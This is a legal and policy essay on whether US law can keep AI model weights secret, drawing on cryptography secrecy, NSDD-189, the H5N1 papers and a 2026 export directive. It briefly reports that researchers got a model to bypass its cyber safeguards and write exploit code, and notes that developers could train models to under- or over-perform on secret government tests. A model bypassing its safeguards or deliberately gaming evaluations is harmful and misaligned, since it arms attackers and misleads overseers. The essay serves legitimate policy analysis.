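Many people think publishing model weights deserves full First Amendment protection. Paradis argues in Lawfare (2024) that language models are models of expressive activity, so courts should treat laws about them as regulations of pure speech. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* treats computer code as speech in its own right and as an integral part of AI models. The Abundance Institute told the US government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment constrains the government's power to limit the publication of open models.

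Other First Amendment arguments focus on model outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that outputs are protected partly because the public has a right to receive information. Courts have barely begun to consider whether outputs are speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first judge to face the question was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech at that early stage, and the case then settled. Protecting outputs also wouldn't necessarily protect the weights file that produces them.

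The argument from scientific use seems stronger. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, study how a model works and build on it. A comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which Rozenshtein discusses in Lawfare, warns that export controls on publishing weights could hinder scientific dialogue. Similar evidence persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*. However, a biologist who shares a virus sample for similar reasons is not obviously engaging in speech.

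Rozenshtein himself regards weights mainly as instructions for machines. Another article in Lawfare, defending a bill to restrict the release of dangerous models, argues that such a law regulates weights for what they do, and that weights generally express nothing. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against First Amendment protection for weights.

The nearest comparison may be with files for 3D-printed guns, which contain strings of numbers describing shapes. People who share these files compare it to publishing a book, and a decade of litigation has not settled whether they are right, according to the University of Richmond. Mark and Scher cite rulings that upheld restrictions on such files, and a 2008 case in which a judge refused to dismiss charges over exporting nuclear simulation software. A court would probably allow a careful restriction on weights, but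 Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators drafting one to assume that weights have strong constitutional protection.

### Why the President could not do it alone

A general born-secret rule for AI would need an act of Congress mainly because of the major questions doctrine. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly gave it that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Clean Air Act let the EPA choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court didn't think this phrase clearly authorised restructuring the energy market. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply.

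*Loper Bright* (2024) made it even harder to rely on an old or vague law. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation when a statute was unclear. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though a careful and consistent agency may still persuade them.

The most likely substitute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden invoked in a 2023 executive order on AI. The act lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones, forbid people to hoard scarce materials and require companies to provide information. These powers exist to help the government obtain things it needs. They might let officials demand reports on large training runs or ask cloud companies to serve approved customers first, but none of them covers keeping a company's product secret. Weights also fit poorly into the category of scarce materials because they are so easy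 to copy. Nobody challenged the 2023 order in court before its repeal, so its legal basis remains untested.

Warren said that he would have granted his injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, because of the harm he expected. Another judge might likewise stop a company from posting one very dangerous file, but that order would not give officials authority over every large model from the moment of its creation.

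### One file, three holders

The table below shows what the government could order under current law for the earlier example of a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, leaving aside nuclear information and export licensing. The weights are the same in each row, and only the people who trained them differ.

| Holder | Keep the file in an accredited facility | Not publish the file | Not publish a paper on the training method |
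|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employee who trained it at work | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| University that trained it with a federal grant | If the grant requires it, or if officials can classify the weights | On the same conditions | On the same conditions, but with a stronger constitutional objection |
| Company that trained it with its own money | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees, or if a court finds an extreme danger | Almost never without agreement |

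A federal employee has almost no claim to publish the weights because they belong to the government. A government laboratory can refuse to release its weights even when they are unclassified. If officials classify them, an employee who leaks them risks prosecution. The government can also enforce secrecy agreements that staff have signed. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book because he had not submitted it for review, although the government didn't claim it contained classified information. The employee could still criticise the laboratory's AI policy in public without revealing secrets.

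The university's position depends largely on the funding agreement. The classification order covers a model that an agency has ordered under a contract. A grant, however, often supports research that the university chose itself, so it is less clear that the university produced the weights "for" the government. An agency that wants control should therefore write security and publication rules into the grant, which the university can refuse. If the agency waits until the model is finished, it may be able to do little except ask for cooperation or stop future funding. The university could also point out that its researchers, like Bernstein, want to publish as part of their scientific work.

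The company can usually ignore a request for secrecy. Officials can offer it a contract with security conditions, but they can't make it put its servers in an accredited facility. Congress could change that. A law that only required better security would raise few free speech problems for a company that never meant to publish its weights. The company would be more likely to object on property grounds. Mark and Scher note that it might seek compensation if the government prevented it from releasing a model it had spent a lot of money to build. It might also be entitled to a hearing before losing a licence, although courts allow officials to act first when the danger is imminent.

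The constitutional obstacle is therefore smallest for weights that the state made and still holds. The government needs no new law to protect them, and its own staff have little right to publish them. This advantage lasts only while the file stays in official hands. The Pentagon Papers were classified when newspapers obtained them, but the government still had to ask the courts to stop publication, and it lost. If a laboratory employee gave weights to a journalist, prosecutors could charge the employee, but to stop the journalist from posting the file, the government would have to meet much the same test it failed in that case.

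## Cryptography and secrecy by agreement, 1978 to 2026

The government can ask private researchers and companies to keep something secret when it can't order them to. It has done so twice over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Around 1980, it asked university researchers to let officials read their papers before publication. In 2026, it asked AI companies to pause research on breaking codes because their models were getting good at it faster than expected.

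### The dispute with university cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It had few rivals outside government until the mid-1970s, when academics began to publish encryption methods good enough for banks and other businesses. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, tried to patent a device for encrypting data. The government issued a secrecy order that barred him from discussing the device under threat of prison. Davida and his university protested publicly, and officials lifted the order within a few months.

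The NSA had a similar experience that year with the Phasorphone, a device that scrambled voices on telephone calls to prevent eavesdropping. According to the online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, the inventors took their case to the press, and the NSA withdrew its secrecy order months later.

In January 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned in a speech that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography could seriously damage the agency's ability to collect foreign intelligence. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed a compromise in which authors would voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but the author would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented from its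 report.

The review never became compulsory, and academic cryptography kept growing. The number of papers the NSA received would be a poor measure of compliance, because an author who disliked the scheme could publish without submitting the paper. In 1985 the government adopted a general policy of not restricting unclassified fundamental research. In the 1990s it also failed in its attempt to control encryption programs themselves, partly through the export licences that Daniel Bernstein challenged.

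### The Invention Secrecy Act

The order against Davida was based on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. Apart from the Atomic Energy Act, this law is probably the closest thing in US law to a born-secret rule, because it can apply to an idea that the government neither owns nor paid for. But an invention becomes secret under the 1951 Act only when officials issue an order.

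The Patent Office passes sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* describes several types of order. The mildest forbid only exports and let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business reasons. The strictest classify the application, so the inventor must store it securely and tell nobody. In peacetime, officials must renew each order every year. Inventors can petition for release and claim compensation, though it may be small. One couple who sued the US Air Force in 2014 settled for $63,000.

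There were 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its stated date, gives 6,543 for 2025, after 102 new orders and 30 removals. The page isn't official, but its figures fit the 2024 total exactly.

Most secrecy orders probably concern work with some government connection. In fiscal 2017, 39 of the 132 new orders covered work by private inventors in which the government had no property interest (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). Officials rarely lift an order, and they lifted only 28 that year. They haven't released the criteria they use, so, as the Federation pointed out, nobody outside the government knows how far the system extends.

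The Act would do little to control model weights because it works through patent applications. A company that wants to keep its weights secret has no reason to apply for a patent, which would normally make the invention public. Officials could use the Act against a new training technique or chip design if its inventor sought a patent, but an AI company can avoid the Act by relying on trade secrecy.

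### The June order and the August framework

The AI arrangement of 2026 began on 2 June with the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to show these models to the government before they share them with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

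Publishing such a test could show foreign hackers which attacks the government fears most and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. But keeping the test secret makes it hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

Officials finished the framework for this voluntary review by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but declined to publish it. Constantin noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

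Some of the contents leaked within days. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open-weight models. During the government's review, models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These are sensible protections for weights, and they don't require classifying anything.

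The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that officials had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group that month.

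Public test results also seem to have stopped appearing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, used to publish reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause these reports while they implemented the executive order. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking the White House to allow publication of the research where possible. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

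### The cryptography findings

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Officials worried, in part, that China might steal the work.

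VandeHei wasn't sure that every company had complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters all three had (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November.

The public first heard about the discoveries from the government on 2 December. The NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing which codes are weak.

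Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the codes and are withholding their methods. They have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and started adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks. They say that the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, don't have these weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

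The table below separates the formally classified parts of this arrangement from the parts that officials or companies are simply not publishing.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Cyber tests and the threshold for covered models | Classified under the June order |
| August framework | Unclassified but unpublished |
| CAISI's recent test results | Unpublished |
| Cryptographic weaknesses and the methods used to find them | Withheld by the companies; no announced classification |
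| Weights of the models that found them | Unclassified company property |

Officials could probably classify the NSA's analysis of the weaknesses, since the government produced it. The classification order doesn't apply as easily to the companies' notes, for the same reason that it doesn't usually apply to their weights.

Oddly, this leaves the weights with less legal protection than the test used to measure them. Stealing the test would show a thief what worries the NSA, but a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model to find the weaknesses again. That might take a lot of computing power, but the thief would know there was something to find, because the companies have now said so. The findings can therefore stay secret for long only if the weights are secure too.

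### Agreement or law

Secrecy by agreement spared officials from having to wait for Congress, define a dangerous model in a statute or defend an injunction in court. The companies came forward on their own, and by VandeHei's account the secret held for months. An article in Lawfare argues that the President doesn't need to force AI companies into a review system, because the leading ones already submit their models for testing and have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

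The 2026 request was also easier to grant than Inman's. Inman was asking academic cryptographers, who build careers on publishing and could each work alone with little equipment. Three companies hold most of the relevant American models, and they already keep their best research to themselves.

But outsiders cannot tell what the rules are. The academics' scheme had a published procedure and a committee to consider disagreements, and an inventor under a secrecy order can petition for release. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them or knowing why officials keep this quiet. A company whose model is rejected or pulled back has no published way to appeal, and the June order expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that such a secret testing regime violates the rule of law.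 Smaller developers have the more practical complaint that private rules let Washington quietly decide who gets a head start, a fear that Nolan (2026) attributes to critics.

An agreement also binds only those who join it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the June order would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Foreign laboratories are outside it, and Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that they would freely do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right and Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

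Soghoian's objection would also apply to a born-secret law, since Congress can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. But the objection is weaker for weights, because a Chinese team can't discover them independently as it could a flaw in a code.

Other critics think the arrangement is too coercive. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only, because in June the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. This criticism is compatible with the worry about firms that decline, because a large American company with government contracts and foreign customers can hardly refuse a request from the NSA, while a foreign company or the publisher of an open-weight model can ignore it.

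Agreement may be enough to protect the cryptographic findings, because they only have to stay secret until most important systems have moved to the new standards. That could take years, but the secret becomes less valuable with each system that moves. Similarly, physicists' voluntary silence about graphite in 1940 had to last only through the war. Model weights stay worth stealing until equally capable models are freely available, and by then the company will have trained a better model that needs protecting. Companies would therefore have to keep renewing their cooperation through changes of management and government.

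The NSA is now considering stronger measures, which according to Geo News would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The measures would be hard on companies that employ experts from all over the world, and one source said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work.

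Clearances would also make it harder for researchers to stop cooperating. A researcher who accepts one signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement that the government can enforce in court, as it did with a former CIA officer's secrecy agreement in *Snepp*. If enough researchers agreed to sign, Congress wouldn't have to pass a born-secret law to bind them.

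## The 1985 policy on fundamental research and open national models

A university that trains a model with a federal grant has a better claim to publish it than a government laboratory's staff do, partly because of a policy that President Reagan adopted in 1985. The policy leaves the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unrestricted as far as possible. Universities often treat the policy as protection against secrecy, but it also directs officials to classify research they think needs controlling.

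### From the Corson report to the directive

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology with military uses. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academies panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study whether open science was partly to blame. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), confirmed that Soviet intelligence gave assignments to some visitors on scientific exchanges. But the panel found a strong consensus that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss.

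The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of these conditions:

- it is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application;
- it has direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques;
- it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit;
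- the United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If we substitute China for the Soviet Union, a very capable AI model could meet most of these conditions. The last is the hardest to meet, because a model fails it as soon as a laboratory elsewhere releases a comparable model.

Some research might meet every condition without being sensitive enough to classify. For this "gray area" the panel suggested written agreements. Under these, a university could exclude nationals of certain countries from a project, and the funding agency could have 60 days to request changes to a paper, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel's example was campus research on integrated circuits that led directly to manufacturing methods. The panel also considered the voluntary review of cryptography papers but thought other fields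 probably could not copy it.

The Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, left much less room for a gray area between classified and unrestricted research. It says that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, agencies are to control it through classification. They may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as statutes provide.

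Scientists had campaigned for such a policy, and *Physics Today* welcomed it in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. A more sceptical article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The exception for statutes is a large gap, because export control laws are statutes and Congress can pass more.

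### The directive's standing in 2026

NSDD-189 is a presidential policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress, but successive administrations have kept it. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, wrote that it "shall remain in effect" while the government reviewed its export controls. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2010 and again in guidance cleared for release in August 2025. According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, the Pentagon presumes under this guidance that the basic research it funds and applied research on university campuses are fundamental unless controls are required.

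The policy is under pressure mainly because of worries about China. In *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, the House Select Committee on the CCP counts about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded research, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that involved Chinese partners. More than 700 involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. COGR notes that people have questioned the accuracy of the underlying data. Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much military benefit China gained from the collaborations.

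The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, responded in January 2026 with *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, which announced a ban on funding fundamental research at listed Chinese military companies and more checks on the people who receive awards. Its *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) prohibits using department funds to collaborate with organisations on a long series of government lists. The matrix still takes its definition of fundamental research from the 1985 directive, though, and a paper written with someone from a listed organisation isn't enough by itself to have a proposal rejected.

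These measures mostly control who takes part in research rather than what they may publish. That is probably why *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, can call the directive "still-current" while describing pressure on its central premise that openness gives the United States an advantage over its rivals.

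The administration wants both openness and tighter security. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, says some foreign governments exploit open research to avoid the cost of doing their own. It also promises to attract foreign talent and roll back overclassification that keeps experts from contributing. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the strategy never mentions open weights and that a more detailed AI plan is still to come.

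### Whether the directive protects weights

The directive doesn't stop an official from classifying publicly funded weights. The executive order's damage test and limits on classifying basic research protect an open model much better than the directive does.

The directive is more of an obstacle to vague controls. For example, an agency might label weights as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but which agencies must protect by law or policy. In 2019 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, argued against using such labels more widely in research. The American Institute of Physics reported that the group found them too unwieldy and thought they could weaken American science.

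That objection is convincing for ideas but less so for a weights file. A researcher can't easily tell which parts of a conversation a vague label covers, but a laboratory can lock up a file without stopping anyone from talking. A strict reading of the directive could also lead to unnecessary secrecy, because an agency that only wanted a university to keep an unfinished model on a secure server might decide it had to classify the model first. Officials don't seem to read the directive that strictly, since the August strategy includes cybersecurity guidelines for researchers.

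All this assumes that weights are a product of fundamental research. The directive's definition excludes "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization", whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* also separates fundamental research from later development work. A large training run looks a lot like production, because engineers follow a plan they have tested on smaller models and produce something customers can use.

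However, scientists use weights as evidence. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that academic researchers often rely on a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. For example, a paper reporting that a model has learned to plan ahead is hard to check without the model's weights.

The policy defines fundamental research by what researchers in a field ordinarily do with their results, which in AI varies by model. University groups usually release their weights, so a small model trained to answer a scientific question is probably a research result. A model that a laboratory builds to an agency's specification, for the agency's staff to use, is probably a product. The definition does not consider how dangerous a model is. A university could make a dangerous model through fundamental research, and the agency would then have to either classify the weights or leave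 them unrestricted.

The export rules have their own version of the 1985 policy, called the fundamental research exclusion. Mayer Brown explains that it covers technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication, as long as the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A laboratory could therefore use the exclusion for a paper on its training method but not for weights it never meant to publish. If those weights were on an export control list, giving the file to a foreign colleague in the same office might need a licence, because US law can treat that as an export (a "deemed export").

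This gives laboratories an awkward incentive to publish everything. A laboratory that promises to do so gets the exclusion, while one that withholds its most capable model may lose the exclusion for that model and then have more paperwork, even though it has done more to keep the weights from foreign governments.

### Classifying a project halfway through

The directive requires agencies to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant or contract. They must also review all their awards periodically, so a university can't assume that an unclassified project will stay unclassified.

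An agency could fund a university to train a model over three years as fundamental research. If a test in the second year showed that the latest checkpoint could break into well-defended computer networks, an official could classify it. Everyone without a clearance would then have to stop using the file, including the people who trained it. The university would probably have no accredited facility, so it would have to send the file to someone who has one. A doctoral student might lose a large part of a thesis. Checkpoints that the team had already posted would remain online.

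Under a grant, the official may not have the power to do this without the university's cooperation, which many universities would be reluctant to give. The Corson panel noted in 1982 that most universities would not do classified work and that some did it only off campus.

An agency could avoid the surprise by writing a condition into the grant, such as a rule that no checkpoint may leave the university until it has passed a security test. But researchers who accept this national security restriction could lose the export exclusion. It would work better to split the project, funding the study of training methods as fundamental research and the large training run as separate, controlled development. COGR reports that Pentagon guidance already takes a similar approach, advising officials to keep inappropriate restrictions off the fundamental parts of awards that involve several organisations.

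Officials would have to make the split before the project starts, when they know least about what the model will be able to do. If they guessed wrong, they would have to deal with a finished result, as the US government did with bird flu research in 2011.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam used H5N1, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu strain. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another, so a version that spread easily could have been catastrophic.

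The research was unclassified and already finished when officials became worried about it. Fouchier had described his results at a conference and submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted one to *Nature*. In December 2011 a government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government asked the scientists and journals to follow this recommendation.

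The request raised a practical problem because officials had no system for deciding who in the world should receive the missing details. Public health researchers wanted the details to look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and the journals wanted a way to get the details to them. Export rules made sharing harder, because details that the authors had agreed to withhold might no longer have counted as fundamental research.

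Flu researchers paused this kind of experiment in January 2012. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and heard that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

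The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. European export rules covered technology related to dangerous viruses but exempted basic scientific research, and the two sides disagreed about whether the paper was exempt. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to require a licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the dispute over the exemption was never really settled.

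Under the American directive, officials could either classify the work or leave it unrestricted, and they tried to find something in between. Classification would have been a poor fit because reviewers had already read the papers, and a US official could hardly have ordered a hospital in Rotterdam to keep its own results in an American accredited facility. The voluntary request also had little force, though it did allow time for a second look. In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy of reviewing certain dangerous biological research earlier. If an agency couldn't reduce the risks enough, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research in line with NSDD-189, or stop funding it.

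The flu case is less discouraging for protecting weights than it first appears, because the argument was about papers, and the altered viruses stayed in secure laboratories throughout. Weights are more like the viruses. The flu papers were difficult to redact because the dangerous mutations were also the main scientific finding, whereas an AI paper can report how a team trained a model and how well it performed without including the weights. A laboratory that kept its weights on its own servers could also withhold them after finishing the paper, since peer reviewers wouldn't normally have received a copy.

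The Dutch part of the story would be just as much of a problem for AI. If laboratories in two countries train a model together, each government can apply its own rules to its own copy, so the weights are only as safe as the less protected copy.

### What secrecy would do to Apertus

Apertus, an open Swiss model, shows how much a public laboratory could lose. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, training code, data preparation methods and many checkpoints under a licence that allows commercial use.

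NSDD-189 doesn't apply in Switzerland. Even without it, an official applying the American damage test would have had trouble justifying secrecy for Apertus, because people could already download more capable models. But suppose Swiss officials had classified the larger version under American-style rules before its release.

The team would have shrunk at once. Most doctoral students at the two universities come from abroad, and investigators often find it hard to check a person's history in another country. Even students who got a clearance would have had to consider their careers, because academic employers judge young researchers by their publications, and three years of work on a secret model might have produced few. New recruits would have known this too, and could have taken a much better-paid job at a company. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* stresses both that America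 needs foreign scientific talent and that new restrictions on research results do harm. A small country that recruits worldwide is probably even more exposed.

Scientists outside the project would have lost the ability to check its claims. With the weights, they can repeat the published tests, compare checkpoints to see when the model learned something, and examine how it represents a language that few other models cover. They can also train it further to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, which is usually impossible for someone who can only send it questions. The government could give a few cleared testers the same access, and they might do excellent work, but they would be less likely to include a specialist who speaks Romansh and could notice that the model gives bad medical advice in that language.

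Secrecy would also have damaged public trust. The developers say they respected websites' opt-outs from AI training and designed the training to discourage the model from memorising text. Anyone can now look for evidence against these claims by trying to make the model recite a particular page. With a secret model, people would have had to take the developers' word. Hospitals and local governments could still have used a secret model through an official service, but they could not have run it on their own machines and kept their data there, which is one attraction of Apertus.

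Supporters of secrecy reasonably reply that a laboratory can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. The Swiss team could have released the smaller model, the code and a full account of the methods, and withheld only the 70-billion-weight file. Students could then have written their theses about the smaller model, and outside researchers could have used it to study most of the same questions more cheaply. Only the people who handled the large file would have needed clearances.

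This would preserve a good deal of the science, but a foreign government could use the published code and methods to make its own version without stealing anything. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger Apertus took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand chips that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could repeat that in about 73 days at full speed. Most universities could not, so the secrecy would mainly keep out researchers it wasn't meant to stop.

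The reply works better for a model that is much more expensive to train, or that learned its dangerous abilities from data the laboratory hasn't released. A thief would then save a lot by taking the file, and the published methods would be of limited help in recreating it. Even so, studying the small model can't settle questions about the large one. Some abilities, and perhaps some faults, appear only in larger models, so outsiders could not use the small model to confirm that the withheld one was safe.

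A laboratory could reasonably accept that loss for one exceptional model and keep publishing the rest. But it would have to tell its staff and partners before training began, because people who joined to build a public model would have good reason to feel cheated if it became a state secret once it worked.

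## The June 2026 export directive and protection short of classification

A government that can't or won't classify a model may still be able to restrict who receives it. Export law applies to certain technology whoever owns it, so it can cover a company's copy of the weights as well as a government's. Other rules protect government information that is sensitive but unclassified. In June 2026 the US government applied export law to two of Anthropic's models, and the company then switched them off for everyone, including Americans.

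### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

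At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for all customers that night.

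Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter made no exceptions for Fable 5. On paper, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore work with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5.

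The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to expand officials' early access to its most capable future models.

The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described the technique as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ban kept little from foreign hackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.

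### The letter and the foreign staff

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by adding it to a public list that shows which countries exporters need a licence for. It can act much faster by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on particular transactions without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It describes the Anthropic letter as unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national.

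The legal grounds were narrower than the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to rule.

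The June letter applied to Anthropic's foreign staff because of the rule on deemed exports. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and green card holders don't count as foreign persons. So if a French engineer on a work visa opened a controlled weights file in San Francisco, Anthropic would legally have exported it to France. Many listed technologies can be exported to France without a licence, but the June letter required one for every country.

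Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought that in the longer run the control would make it very hard for American companies to recruit the foreign experts they depend on.

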